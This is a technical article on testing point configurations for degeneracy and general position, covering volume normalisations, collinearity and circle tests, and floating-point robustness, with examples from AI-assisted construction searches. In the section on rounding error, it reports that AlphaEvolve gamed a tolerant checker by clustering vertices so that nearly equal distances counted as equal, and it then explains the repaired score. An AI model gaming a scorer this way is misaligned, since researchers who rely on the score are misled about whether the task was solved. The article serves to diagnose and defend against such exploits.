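The same confusion appears in textbooks on numerical methods. Gezerlis and Williams (2020), in *Six textbook mistakes in computational physics*, criticize the claim that a matrix is nearly singular when its determinant is close to zero. They multiply the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) by 10⁻⁵ and by 10⁵. The determinants have absolute values 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ and 2 × 10¹⁰, but both matrices have a condition number of 15. The condition number measures how strongly small errors in the matrix can affect the solution of a linear system. Geometrically, the two matrices describe triangles of the same shape, but the sides of one are ten billion times as long as those of the other.

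### Three ways to normalise

One remedy is to divide the volume by the diameter to the power d. Licht calls this ratio fullness, while Dal Poz Kouřimská and Wintraecken (2026), in *Generalized altitudes and their bounds*, call it fatness. Moving, rotating, reflecting or uniformly scaling the simplex does not change the ratio. For the small ten-dimensional simplex, the fullness is about 8.6 × 10⁻⁹, which is still tiny because of the factor 1/d!. Dividing by the regular simplex's value of 2.9 × 10⁻⁸ gives 0.30, on a scale where 0 is flat and 1 is regular.

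A second option is to divide |det(v₁, …, v_d)| by the product of the edge lengths |v₁| × … × |v_d|. By Hadamard's inequality, the result is at most 1, and it equals 1 exactly when the edges are mutually perpendicular. In the plane, it is the sine of the angle between the two edges. The small ten-dimensional simplex has a value of 1 at the origin, with no correction for dimension. *On the KZ Reduction* (2017) uses the reciprocal, called the orthogonality defect, to measure how far basis vectors are from being perpendicular.

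Rescaling individual edges doesn't change this second ratio, so it can miss thin simplices. The triangle (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 0.01) scores 1 at the origin, where it has a right angle, but only 0.01 at (1, 0). The checker should compute the ratio at every vertex and keep the smallest value, or the result will depend on which point the submission lists first.

The third option divides the volume of the simplex by the volume of the convex hull of the whole configuration. Invertible affine maps, including stretching, do not change this ratio, so it suits scores with the same invariance, such as the hull-normalised Heilbronn score.

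| Quantity | Moving, rotating or reflecting | Scaling all axes by s | Stretching one axis by s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | unchanged | multiplied by s^d | multiplied by s |
| Volume ÷ diameter^d | unchanged | unchanged | usually changes |
| Determinant ÷ product of edge lengths | unchanged | unchanged | usually changes |
| Volume ÷ hull volume | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |

A ratio that doesn't change under stretching can't show that the whole configuration is nearly flat. In the unit square, each triangle of three corners has half the area of the hull. If the square is squeezed to a height of 10⁻⁹, each triangle still has half the area of the hull, but its area divided by the squared diameter falls from 0.25 to 5 × 10⁻¹⁰. If the configuration has only d + 1 points, the simplex is the hull, so the ratio is 1, or 0/0 if the points lie in a hyperplane.

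When the task fixes a region, the region's size can set the scale. *Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs* (2026) includes a prompt for placing 11 points in an equilateral triangle with side 1. The score divides the smallest area of any triangle formed by three of the points by the container's area, √3/4, so that it can be compared with results for containers of other sizes. A submission cannot make this denominator zero because the task fixes it.

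### Small volume and flat shape

Even in fixed units, a small volume can arise in several ways. These three triangles all have a determinant of 10⁻⁶ and an area of 5 × 10⁻⁷:

| Vertices | Diameter | Shortest edge | Smallest height |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), (1, 0), (0.5, 10⁻⁶) | 1 | 0.5 | 10⁻⁶ |
| (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 10⁻⁶) | 1 | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ |
| (0, 0), (0.001, 0), (0, 0.001) | 0.0014 | 0.001 | 0.0007 |

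The first triangle is a needle, with three well-separated points almost on a line. In the second, two points almost coincide. The third is well-shaped but small.

The smallest height distinguishes the third triangle from the other two. *The Stability of Delaunay Triangulations* (2013) calls a simplex degenerate when its affine hull has too low a dimension, and poorly shaped when one of its heights is relatively small. Licht calls the smallest height divided by the diameter the thickness. It is about 0.5 for the third triangle and 10⁻⁶ for the first two. The shortest edge distinguishes the cluster from the needle.

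The checker can compute the heights with the volume formulas it already uses. A simplex's volume is its height times the size of its base, divided by d, so each height is d times the volume divided by the size of the opposite face. The largest face therefore gives the smallest height. In three-dimensional space, the Gram determinant gives the size of each face.

Edge lengths alone can't replace the height in three or more dimensions. Dal Poz Kouřimská and Wintraecken use the tetrahedron with vertices (0, 1, 0), (0, −1, 0), (1, 0, h) and (−1, 0, h). When h is small, the four points are close to the corners of a square. Two edges have length 2 and the other four are about 1.41 long, but every height is about 2h. This shape is called a sliver, and *Taming Slivers* (2026) warns that quality measures based only on edge lengths may fail to identify it.

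Including the volume in such a measure fixes the problem. *Adaptive Volumetric Parameterization of Simply Connected 3-Manifolds with Applications* (2026) uses the mean-ratio quality, which is 12 × (3 × volume)^(2/3) divided by the sum of the six squared edge lengths. It equals 1 for a regular tetrahedron and about 0.00012 for the sliver with h = 10⁻⁶.

Fullness also detects slivers, but it is much lower for needles of similar thickness. One of Licht's examples is a needle with vertices (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0), (1, ε, 0) and (1, 0, ε), whose volume is ε²/6. With ε = 0.01, its thickness is about 0.007 and its fullness about 1.7 × 10⁻⁵. The sliver with h = 0.01 has a similar thickness, 0.01, but its fullness is about 8.3 × 10⁻⁴, 50 times as large. A fullness threshold of 10⁻⁴ would reject the needle and accept the sliver, though both are about equally close to flat.

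In the plane, the choice between fullness and thickness makes no difference, because a triangle's smallest height is always the one on its longest side, so the fullness is exactly half the thickness. *Riemannian simplices and triangulations* (2014) notes that the two measures coincide for triangles, using a normalisation that removes the factor of one half.

Thickness is measured relative to a simplex's own diameter, so to set a threshold from the accuracy of the data, the checker should use the smallest height itself. Suppose each vertex may be up to r away from its true position. If the true points lie in a hyperplane, every submitted vertex is within r of it, so the whole simplex fits between two parallel hyperplanes 2r apart. Dal Poz Kouřimská and Wintraecken show that a simplex with smallest height H contains a ball of radius H/(d + 1). This ball must also fit between the two hyperplanes,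 so H is at most (d + 1)r. If H is larger than that, the true simplex is not flat.

In space the bound is 4r, and it can't be lowered because of slivers. Moving each vertex of the sliver by h/2 towards the plane halfway between its two long edges flattens it. If r = h/2, the sliver's original height is almost exactly 2h, or 4r. A rule requiring only a height above 2r would accept slivers that might be rounded versions of four coplanar points.

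### The smallest simplex and the whole hull

The checker can test a whole configuration for flat subsets by computing the volume for every group of d + 1 points and taking the minimum. *Contrastive Concept-Tree Search for LLM-Assisted Algorithm Discovery* (2026) describes such an evaluator for 11 points in a triangle. The evaluator rejects output with the wrong shape or with infinite or undefined entries, then returns the smallest area among the 165 triangles formed by the points.

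If the minimum simplex volume is positive in exact arithmetic, no d + 1 points lie in one hyperplane. If the list has at least d + 1 points, they are also distinct and span the space, because a repeated point or a list lying in one hyperplane would give a simplex of volume zero. In three dimensions, no three of these points lie on a line, because adding any fourth point would give a tetrahedron of volume zero.

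When the diameter is known, the smallest triangle area also gives a lower bound on the triangles' heights and the distances between points. Let m be the smallest triangle area in a plane configuration of diameter D. No side is longer than D, so every height is at least 2m/D, and so is the distance between any two points. In the 11-point configuration that Georgiev and colleagues report, every triangle has area at least 0.0365 inside an equilateral triangle of area 1, whose side is about 1.52. Any two of the points are therefore at least 0.048 apart, so a separate test for clusters is unnecessary.

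Checking the volume of the convex hull is a much weaker test, because that volume is positive exactly when the affine rank is d. Like the rank test, it misses repeated points and flat subsets.

A large hull doesn't guarantee general position either. Dillon proves that n distinct integer points in d dimensions that don't all lie in one hyperplane have a hull of volume at least (n − d)/d!, which is 4 for ten points in the plane. The points (0, 0), (1, 0), …, (8, 0) and (0, 1) have a hull of exactly this area, eight times the smallest nonzero area of an integer triangle. But nine of the ten points lie on one line, so 84 of the 120 triangles they form have area zero.

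## General position: no three collinear, no four coplanar, no four on a circle

A configuration in d-dimensional space is in general position when no d + 1 of its points lie in one hyperplane. In the plane, this means no three points lie on a line, and in three-dimensional space, no four points lie in a plane. Full affine rank is a much weaker condition because it requires only one group of d + 1 points to form a simplex with non-zero volume, while general position requires every such group to do so.

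In d dimensions, a general-position test that forbids d + 1 points in a common hyperplane also forbids k + 2 points in a flat of any smaller dimension k. In space, for example, forbidding four coplanar points already forbids three collinear ones. Suppose k + 2 points lie in a flat of dimension k, where k is less than d − 1. Each further point raises the dimension of the affine hull by at most 1, so adding any d − 1 − k points gives d + 1 points in a common hyperplane. The case k = 0 covers two copies of the same point.

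A coplanarity test on every group of four points also catches three collinear points, but only if there is a fourth point. A list of three collinear points in space contains no group of four, so a program that loops over such groups will not detect the collinearity. The checker should first confirm that there are at least four points.

Definitions of general position also vary. *Point Sets with Small Integer Coordinates and no Large Convex Polygons* (Duque, Fabila-Monroy and Hidalgo-Toscano, 2016) defines it in the plane as no three points on a line. *Maximal integral point sets over ℤ²* (2008) also forbids four points on a circle, and *Integral point sets over ℤₙᵐ* (2008) uses "semi-general position" when only collinear triples are forbidden. The corners of a square satisfy the first definition but not the second, so a task should state which condition it means.

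### Finding collinear triples

The direct test computes one orientation determinant for every group of d + 1 points. There are C(n, d + 1) such groups, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k objects from n. The count is small for most construction problems but grows quickly:

| Points | Triples | Pairs | Groups of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,140 | 190 | 4,845 |
| 100 | 161,700 | 4,950 | 3,921,225 |
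| 1,000 | 166,167,000 | 499,500 | 41,417,124,750 |

In the plane, a program can find collinear triples by comparing the directions between pairs of points. For each point p, it computes the direction from p to every other point, treating opposite directions as equal, and sorts the results so that equal directions are next to each other. Two other points have the same direction from p exactly when they lie on a line with p.

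For the points (1, 1), (3, 2), (2, 5) and (7, 4), the differences from the first point are (2, 1), (1, 4) and (6, 3). Dividing each difference by the greatest common divisor of its coordinates turns (6, 3) into (2, 1), which matches the first difference. The points (1, 1), (3, 2) and (7, 4) are therefore collinear. A difference of (0, 0) has no direction, but it means a point is repeated, so the checker can reject the points at once.

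The program needs to compare each p only with the points after it in the list, because it finds every collinear triple from its earliest member. For 1,000 points, that means computing 499,500 directions instead of 166 million determinants. Sorting the directions takes time proportional to n² log n and memory proportional to n, the limits that Bowdoin College's *Assignment 1* sets in a computational geometry course. With integer coordinates of moderate size, the program can store the reduced directions in a hash table instead, which reduces the expected time to about n².

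Gajentaan and Overmars (1995), in *On a class of O(n^2) problems in computational geometry*, describe a method that takes time proportional to n² without hashing. It replaces each point (a, b) with a line, for example y = ax − b. Points on a common line y = mx + c become lines through the point (m, −c). The program computes all crossings of the n lines and looks for one where three lines meet. Points with the same x-coordinate become parallel lines, so it must check vertical triples separately. Aronov, Ezra and colleagues (2022), in *Space-Efficient Collinearity Testing*, reduced the working memory to order √n while keeping the expected time at order n².

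A search that moves one point at a time can do even less work. If the old configuration was in general position, any new collinear triple must include the moved point. For 65 points in the plane, the program then computes only the 64 directions from that point to the others, compared with 43,680 determinants for a full test. In a search that examines millions of candidates, this saving matters more than the choice between sorting and hashing. The final checker should still test the whole submission, because the search's records may be wrong.

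### Why no much faster test is known

Gajentaan and Overmars also explain why nobody should expect a much faster test soon. They start from a problem called 3SUM, which asks whether a list of n integers contains three that add up to zero. Their construction turns each integer x into the point (x, x³). For three different integers a, b and c, the orientation determinant of the corresponding points is

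(b − a)(c − a)(c − b)(a + b + c).

The first three factors are not zero, so the points are collinear exactly when a + b + c = 0. For example, −3, 1 and 2 add up to zero, and the points (−3, −27), (1, 1) and (2, 8) all lie on the line y = 7x − 6.

A much faster collinearity test would therefore give a much faster algorithm for 3SUM. Researchers long conjectured that 3SUM needs order n² time. Cardinal and Sharir (2022), in *Improved Algebraic Degeneracy Testing*, recount that Grønlund and Pettie found a slightly faster algorithm in 2014, but that no one knows whether the exponent 2 can be lowered. For collinear triples, Cardinal and Sharir knew of no algorithm even slightly faster than order n².

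In *Better lower bounds on detecting affine and spherical degeneracies*, Erickson and Seidel (1993) proved a lower bound for programs that learn about the points only through sidedness queries, which ask whether a point lies above, on or below the hyperplane through d others. In the worst case, these programs need at least on the order of n^d queries, and known algorithms match this bound.

The proof uses a set of points in general position with about n^d "collapsible" simplices. An adversary can flatten any one of these simplices without changing the orientation of any other. If the program never queries some collapsible simplex, it gets the same answers for the original set and the flattened one, so it can't tell them apart, although only the original is in general position.

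Several of the original proofs contained an error. In some cases, Erickson and Seidel had built a set for an easier problem that ignored certain collapses, then moved its points slightly to remove those collapses. They acknowledge in their *Erratum to Better Lower Bounds on Detecting Affine and Spherical Degeneracies* (1997) that this step depends on a false claim. Erickson's *New lower bounds for convex hull problems in odd dimensions* (1999) gives correct proofs of the bound for hyperplanes in every dimension and of a similar bound for circles in the plane. The erratum lists the corresponding bound of order n^(d+1) for spheres in arbitrary dimension as an open problem.

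Munteanu, Omlor and Phillips (2026), in *Hardness of High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, state the conjecture that programs using other operations cannot do better, meaning that no algorithm runs in time n^(d−c) for any positive constant c. They add that practically all known algorithms rely on sidedness queries. The running time is not an obstacle for a checker with a hundred points in two or three dimensions, but it limits what a task can demand of large or high-dimensional configurations.

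### When the dimension is part of the input

All these running times are for fixed d. If the dimension grows with the number of points, the number of groups can grow exponentially. For example, 40 points in 20 dimensions contain about 131 billion groups of 21.

Problems closely related to testing for general position are NP-complete when the dimension is not fixed, so they have no polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP. *Some NP-Complete Problems in Linear Programming* (Chandrasekaran, Kabadi and Murty, 1982) proves this for testing whether a linear program is degenerate. *Degeneracy Testing*, an entry in a survey of polytope problems, reports the same for testing whether more than d facets meet at some corner of a d-dimensional polytope given by inequalities. In any fixed dimension, a program can test this in polynomial time by listing all the corners.

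Duality exchanges facets and corners, so the polytope problem is equivalent to deciding whether some facet of a convex hull contains more than d of the given points. This tests coplanarity only on the boundary of the hull. A general-position test must also consider hyperplanes that cut through the hull, so the result does not carry over automatically, but it gives little reason to hope for a fast test.

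The exhaustive test is unnecessary if the points come from a formula that is proven to give general position. For example, the points (t, t², …, t^d) for different values of t are in general position. Substituting such a point into the equation of a hyperplane gives a non-zero polynomial in t of degree at most d, which has at most d roots, so no hyperplane contains d + 1 of the points. The checker only has to confirm that the values of t differ and that the coordinates follow the formula.

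### Adding the squared length to detect circles

Some problems also forbid four points on a circle. A circle in the plane has an equation of the form

x² + y² + ax + by + c = 0.

If we give each point (x, y) a third coordinate z = x² + y², the equation becomes z + ax + by + c = 0, which describes a plane. Four points on a circle therefore turn into four coplanar points in space, and an ordinary orientation determinant detects them. Its rows are

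(x, y, x² + y², 1).

For the rectangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0), (0, 4) and (2, 4), the third coordinates are 0, 4, 16 and 20. All four new points satisfy z = 2x + 4y, so the determinant is zero.

In d dimensions, each row holds a point's d coordinates, its squared length and a 1, and the determinant tests whether d + 2 points lie on a common sphere. Munteanu and colleagues mention the same change of coordinates as the standard way to turn problems about balls into problems about half-spaces one dimension higher. The faster search methods also work in these coordinates, so a program can look for four points on a circle in time of order n³ instead of testing all C(n, 4) groups.

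The four-point determinant is zero exactly when all four points lie on one circle or one line. This is because a zero determinant means the points lie on a common plane αx + βy + γz + δ = 0 in the new space, where z = x² + y². If γ is not zero, dividing by it gives the equation of a circle. If γ is zero, the equation is αx + βy + δ = 0, which is a line. A group with a repeated point always gives zero, because any three points lie on a common circle or line.

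A nonzero value of this determinant does not rule out three collinear points. For example, the points (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 1) pass the test, although the first three are collinear. Since the first point is the origin, the determinant reduces, up to sign, to that of the matrix with rows (1, 0, 1), (2, 0, 4) and (0, 1, 1), which is −2. The determinant is nonzero because no circle contains three collinear points, and the fourth point is not on their line.

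Adding more points to the test doesn't help, because each group of three collinear points and one other point can pass in the same way. A checker for "no three on a line and no four on a circle" needs both the three-point and the four-point determinants. In space, by contrast, the coplanarity test on groups of four also detects collinear triples, so they don't need a separate test.

Stretching one axis preserves lines but turns circles into ellipses. For example, the points (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) lie on a circle, but they no longer lie on any circle after their x-coordinates are doubled. A checker may rescale the axes separately before a collinearity test, but not before a circle test. Scaling both axes by s multiplies the circle determinant by s⁴ and area by s², so a fixed threshold on the determinant depends more strongly on the units than one on area.

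### No five points on a sphere or a plane

One of the AlphaEvolve problems uses the three-dimensional version of this determinant. It asks for the largest subset of an n × n × n integer grid in which no five points lie on a common sphere or a common plane. The determinant for five points is zero in exactly these two cases, so one test covers both. The coordinates are integers, and for n = 12 Hadamard's inequality limits the determinant to about 1.7 × 10¹⁰, so the checker can compute it exactly and compare it with zero. For 33 points, it must test 237,336 groups of five.

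The rule allows four points in a plane, so it is weaker than general position in space. The stricter version, in d dimensions, allows no d + 1 points on a hyperplane and no d + 2 on a sphere. *Rational normal curves as no-(d+2)-on-Q-quadric sets* (2025) treats this version as a separate problem and calls it "sharp".

A checker that added a general-position test as a precaution would reject a known valid solution. *PatternBoost* (2024), an earlier project that used AI to find constructions, lists this solution, a set of eight points for n = 3. Three of the points, (1, 3, 3), (2, 2, 2) and (3, 1, 1), are evenly spaced on a line, and four of them, (1, 1, 3), (2, 2, 2), (2, 2, 3) and (3, 3, 2), lie in the plane x = y.

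The rule forbids four points on a circle once there is a fifth point. If the fifth point lies in the plane of the circle, all five are coplanar. Otherwise, some sphere contains the circle and the fifth point. The rule also forbids four points on a line, since any fifth point lies in a plane with them.

Suk and White (2024), in *A note on the no-(d+2)-on-a-sphere problem*, give a simple upper bound. The grid consists of n horizontal planes, and each can contain at most four chosen points, so there are at most 4n points in total. For small n, Georgiev and colleagues report these results:

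| n | Earlier AI-assisted search | AlphaEvolve | Upper bound 4n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 20 | 21 | 28 |
| 8 | 22 | 23 | 32 |
| 9 | 25 | 26 | 36 |
| 10 | 27 | 28 | 40 |
| 11 | – | 31 | 44 |
| 12 | – | 33 | 48 |

The earlier search had been optimized for graphics processors, while AlphaEvolve used much slower ordinary processors. Georgiev and colleagues attribute the gain to the thousands of unusual local search methods that AlphaEvolve tried. Every entry is a lower bound on the maximum, and the gap to 4n remains wide.

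For large n, *Large grid subsets without many cospherical points* (2025) gives an explicit construction of n − o(n) points, which matches the upper bound up to a constant factor. The later paper on AlphaEvolve cites a weaker lower bound of n^(3/4 − o(1)), where o(1) tends to zero as n grows. That bound comes from work that includes Suk and White's construction, which improved on Thiele's older bound of order √n.

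Before presenting its own construction, *Large grid subsets without many cospherical points* identifies an obstacle to the obvious way of building such a set, which is to choose points on a curve that meets every sphere only a few times. A curve of degree k typically meets a sphere in 2k points, counting complex points and points at infinity. In space, at most four intersections would require k to be at most 2. But every irreducible curve of degree 2 lies in a plane, where the rule allows only four points in total.

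### Convex polygons and the collinear shortcut

The Erdős–Szekeres problem is to find how many points in general position are needed to force a convex polygon with k corners. Erdős and Szekeres constructed sets of 2^(k−2) points with no such polygon, and they conjectured that one more point is always enough. The conjecture is true for k up to 6. Disproving it for k = 7 would require finding 33 points in general position with no convex heptagon.

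Georgiev and colleagues had AlphaEvolve minimize the number of convex k-gons among 2^(k−2) + 1 points. As in the hexagon task, points on a line would get the best score without the condition of general position, so the score was minus infinity if two points were too close together or three points formed a triangle with too small an area.

For every k up to 8, AlphaEvolve found 2^(k−2) points with no convex k-gon, matching the known constructions. With one more point, its best configuration always contained exactly one convex k-gon. For k up to 6, a count of zero is impossible, so the general-position guard worked in those cases. For k = 7 and k = 8, the results agree with the conjecture but don't prove it.

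In exact arithmetic, the checker could accept every triangle with non-zero area, however small. Squeezing a configuration along one axis doesn't change which of its points form convex polygons, so a thin configuration has no advantage over its stretched copy. Georgiev and colleagues give floating-point problems as one reason for the guard, since rounding can make the checker miss a convex polygon in a very thin configuration. But a positive threshold might reject valid configurations that need very small triangles.

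Duque and colleagues quote an older book by Brass, Moser and Pach, which says that the coordinates of the 16-point Erdős–Szekeres set are too large for a reasonable illustration and suggests that exponentially large coordinates may be necessary. Duque and colleagues showed that they are not, by placing an n-point Erdős–Szekeres set in a grid whose side grows as n², apart from logarithmic factors.

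Their grid sizes make it possible to check whether a threshold is safe. If the longer side of the grid has length G and we shrink the set to fit into a unit square, the minimum area of 1/2 for integer triangles becomes 1/(2G²):

| Set | Grid | Guaranteed smallest area in a unit square |
|---|---|---|
| 16 points, Duque and colleagues | 58 × 62 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 16 points, Kalbfleisch and Stanton | 6970 × 1828 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
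| 32 points, Duque and colleagues | 230 × 310 | 5.2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 64 points, from the general formula | side about 4.5 × 10⁸ | 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁸ |

An area threshold of 10⁻⁶ would accept the compact sets of 16 and 32 points but might reject Kalbfleisch and Stanton's older coordinates for the same 16-point construction. Whether a correct answer passes can therefore depend on the coordinates used.

The formula guarantees almost nothing for 64 points, but its bound is very loose. For 16 points, it gives a side of more than 12 million, when 62 is enough. AlphaEvolve's result is better evidence. Its 64 points contain no convex octagon and passed the guard, so the threshold did not exclude every extremal set for k = 8. It could still exclude a counterexample to the conjecture, if one exists and needs triangles smaller than the threshold allows.

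A minimum triangle area excludes patterns that require too fine a grid. Suppose that every triangle of a configuration in the unit square has area at least ε. Rounding every coordinate to the nearest multiple of δ = ε/3 changes each orientation determinant by at most 4δ + 2δ². This is less than 2ε, the determinant's minimum absolute value, so no triangle changes its orientation. The rounded points therefore form the same convex polygons and fit into a grid with about 3/ε steps per side. With ε = 10⁻⁶, a search can only find patterns that also exist in a grid of about three million by three million.

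That is enough for known Erdős–Szekeres sets of moderate size, but it is a restriction in a related problem. A convex polygon is empty if no other point of the configuration lies inside it. Horton constructed arbitrarily large sets with no empty convex heptagon, and every such construction Duque and colleagues knew of was based on his. They also cite a proof that Horton's sets don't fit into any grid whose side grows only as a power of n. By the rounding argument, the smallest triangle must then shrink faster than any fixed power of 1/n. A fixed threshold, or one such as 1/n⁵, would therefore reject all of these solutions once n is large enough. Integer coordinates and an exact test for zero avoid the problem, but the integers become very large.

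### Points at whole-number distances

A second problem asks for points in the plane whose pairwise distances are all integers. It is trivial if the points can all lie on a line, since (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 0) and so on work for any number of points. It is still too easy when no three points may be collinear.

Requiring full rank does little to rule out collapsed configurations. The ten points (0, 12), (0, 0), (±5, 0), (±9, 0), (±16, 0) and (±35, 0) span the plane and all the distances between them are integers, but nine of them lie on one line. By Pythagoras's theorem, the distances from (0, 12) to the other points are 12, 13, 15, 20 and 37.

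Anning and Erdős proved in 1945 that an infinite set of points with integer distances must lie on a line. A short proof starts with three points A, B and C of the set that are not collinear. For any other point P in the set, the distances from P to A and B differ by an integer from 0 to AB, so P lies on one of AB + 1 curves, which are hyperbolas or, in the extreme cases, straight lines. P also lies on one of AC + 1 other curves, given by its distances to A and C. Two such curves meet in at most four points, so there are at most 4(AB + 1)(AC + 1) positions for P. If AB = 3 and AC = 4, for example, the set can contain at most 80 further points.

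The theorem allows finite sets of any size away from a line, and a circle provides them. Choose angles whose sine and cosine are both rational, such as the angles of right triangles with integer sides. For each such angle α, place a point on the unit circle at angle 2α. The distance between the points for α and β is 2|sin(α − β)|, which is rational because

sin(α − β) = sin α cos β − cos α sin β.

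Multiplying all the coordinates by a common denominator of the distances makes the distances integers. No three of these points are collinear, so the configuration passes the usual general-position test.

This is why Erdős asked for sets of points with integer pairwise distances, no three on a line and no four on a circle. Kreisel and Kurz (2008), in *There are integral heptagons, no three points on a line*, found two such sets of seven points. They had expected little success, because there are only a few such six-point sets with diameter up to 20,000. As of 2024, no one had published such a set of eight points or a proof that none exists.

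A checker for this problem can work from a table of integer distances instead of rounded coordinates. Three points are collinear exactly when the largest of their three distances is the sum of the other two. By Ptolemy's theorem, four points A, B, C and D lie on a common circle or line exactly when one of the products AB × CD, AC × BD and AD × BC equals the sum of the other two. In a rectangle with sides 3 and 4, the products are 9, 16 and 25, and 9 + 16 = 25. The checker must also confirm that the distances belong to points in the plane, which it can do with the Cayley–Menger determinant.

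Ptolemy's test, like the four-point determinant, can miss a collinear triple. The points (−3, 0), (0, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 4) have distances 3, 3, 6, 5, 4 and 5. The three products are 15, 24 and 15, and none is the sum of the other two, so the points pass. Only the three-point test detects that the first three points are collinear, because 3 + 3 = 6.

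## Near-collapse, rounding error and exact arithmetic

Erdős also asked whether every convex polygon has a vertex with no four other vertices at the same distance from it. He had first conjectured this with three in place of four, but Danzer disproved that version by finding a convex polygon in which every vertex has three others at the same distance from it. Fishburn and Reeds later found one in which this distance is the same for every vertex.

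Georgiev and colleagues had AlphaEvolve search for a counterexample in which every vertex has four other vertices at the same distance from it. The first checker accepted distances that agreed to high numerical precision. AlphaEvolve put many of the vertices so close together that the checker treated their distances from another vertex as equal. Tao mentions this case in his blog post.

### A score that clusters cannot win

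Such a checker can fail on just twelve points. One example is an equilateral triangle of side 1 with each corner replaced by a cluster of four points on the triangle's circumscribed circle, each a tiny distance s from the next. The twelve points form a convex polygon. From any vertex, the distances to the four points of another cluster differ by at most 3s, so with s = 10⁻¹² they agree to eleven decimal places. The points are still distinct and no three are collinear, so with enough decimals the polygon passes every exact test in the previous sections.

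Georgiev and colleagues repaired the score in two steps. They first rescaled the polygon to have diameter 1. For each vertex, the checker then sorted the distances to all other vertices and picked the four consecutive distances with the smallest total gap. If these are d₁, …, d₄ with mean d, the "equidistance error" is the largest of the ratios d/dᵢ and dᵢ/d, and the score of the vertex is

equidistance error ÷ (shortest side)².

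The shortest side, s, must be squared because dividing by s alone fails for some arrangements of clusters. If each cluster lies on a short arc centred on a vertex of the next cluster, that vertex is exactly equidistant from all four points on the arc. The other vertices in its cluster are at most 3s from it, and each one's distances to those four points differ from their mean by at most about 4.5s². Dividing this bound by s gives 4.5s, which still shrinks to zero as the clusters tighten, but dividing it by s² gives a constant.

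Fixing the diameter stops a search from lowering the score simply by enlarging the polygon, which doesn't change the equidistance error because that error is a ratio. It also guards against moving one vertex so far away that all the others are nearly equidistant from it. After rescaling to the fixed diameter, those other vertices lie close together and the shortest side is tiny.

The published formula needs two adjustments. The ratio d/dᵢ equals 1 when the distances are equal, so the error as printed is never below 1. If low scores are good, an exact counterexample with shortest side 0.1 would score 1/0.01 = 100, worse than the 1.1/0.04 = 27.5 for a polygon with shortest side 0.2 and distances 10 per cent off. Subtracting 1 from the ratio fixes this. Also, every vertex of a counterexample must succeed, so the polygon's score should be that of its worst vertex. The paper uses the minimum of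 the vertices' scores, which is the worst score only if errors count as negative numbers.

With the repaired score, AlphaEvolve found polygons in which every vertex has at least three other vertices equidistant from it, but none in which every vertex has four. Georgiev and colleagues had reported no counterexample as of the paper's December 2025 revision.

### How a determinant gets the wrong sign

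The cluster exploit relied on a tolerance, but removing tolerances doesn't make floating-point tests reliable. Kettner, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2006), in *Classroom Examples of Robustness Problems in Geometric Computations*, studied the orientation determinant of three points p, q and r in the plane, computed in the usual way as

(q₁ − p₁)(r₂ − p₂) − (q₂ − p₂)(r₁ − p₁).

Double-precision numbers ("doubles") have 53 significant binary digits, so the gap between neighbouring doubles grows with their size. Let u = 2⁻⁵³, or about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶. Doubles between 0.5 and 1 are u apart, those between 8 and 16 are 16u apart, and those between 256 and 512 are 512u apart.

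One of the experiments in the paper fixes q = (12, 12) and r = (24, 24) and moves p through a tiny grid near (0.5, 0.5). Take p = (0.5 + 44u, 0.5 + 52u), which lies just above the line y = x through q and r. The true determinant is 12 × (52u − 44u) = 96u, so it is positive. The four subtractions already lose some of the digits that matter:

| Difference | True value | Computed value |
|---|---|---|
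| q₁ − p₁ | 11.5 − 44u | 11.5 − 48u |
| r₂ − p₂ | 23.5 − 52u | 23.5 − 64u |
| q₂ − p₂ | 11.5 − 52u | 11.5 − 48u |
| r₁ − p₁ | 23.5 − 44u | 23.5 − 32u |

The product of the first two computed values is about 270.25 − 1864u, which rounds to 270.25 − 2048u. The product of the other two is about 270.25 − 1496u, which rounds to 270.25 − 1536u. Subtracting gives −512u, so the computer places p on the wrong side of the line.

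This effect is called cancellation. The final subtraction is exact, but the two products agree in their first 15 or so digits. Those digits cancel, and what remains is mostly earlier rounding error.

Kettner and colleagues distinguish three kinds of sign error, and all of them occur with simple points:

| p | q | r | True determinant | Computed | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5 + 5u) | (12, 12) | (24, 24) | 60u | 0 | rounding to zero |
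| (3u, 9u) | (1, 3) | (3, 9) | 0 | −16u | perturbed zero |
| (0.5 + 44u, 0.5 + 52u) | (12, 12) | (24, 24) | 96u | −512u | sign inversion |

A general-position test rejects a valid configuration if a nonzero determinant is rounded to zero, and accepts a collinear triple if rounding error makes a zero determinant nonzero. An inverted sign doesn't affect a test that only checks whether the determinant is zero, but it can make a count of convex polygons wrong, because that count depends on which way each triple turns.

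The result can also depend on the order of the points. The formula subtracts p from q and r, and Kettner and colleagues got different patterns of errors when they subtracted q or r instead. A checker that computes each triple only once may therefore accept a list of points in one order and reject it in another.

An error in the orientation test for a single triple of points can cause a large error in the score. A common convex hull algorithm starts with a triangle and adds the other points one at a time, using orientation tests to check whether each lies outside the current hull. In one of the paper's examples, the first four points lie almost on the line y = x. A single wrong sign makes the program discard the fourth point, although it is clearly a corner of the hull, and the program never corrects the mistake. In a variant where the discarded point is much farther away, the true hull can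 be larger than the computed one by any factor. A hull-normalised score divides by the hull's area, so such an error makes the score too high. Other inputs can make the program run for ever.

Two popular remedies don't work. Using floating-point numbers with 64 significant binary digits may reduce the number of wrong answers, but some remain. The other remedy is to treat every determinant below a small tolerance as zero. When Kettner and colleagues tried this with a tolerance of 10⁻¹⁰, the band of points classed as collinear became wider, but its edges were as ragged as before, because rounding still determines which points close to the threshold pass.

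Restricting the coordinates helps more. If they all lie between 0.5 and 1, or more generally differ by at most a factor of two, the subtractions are exact by a theorem of Sterbenz. The only possible sign error is then a non-zero determinant rounding to zero, so a non-zero computed value proves that the three stored points are not collinear. If the computed value is zero, the points may or may not be collinear.

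### Shewchuk's method: more precision only when needed

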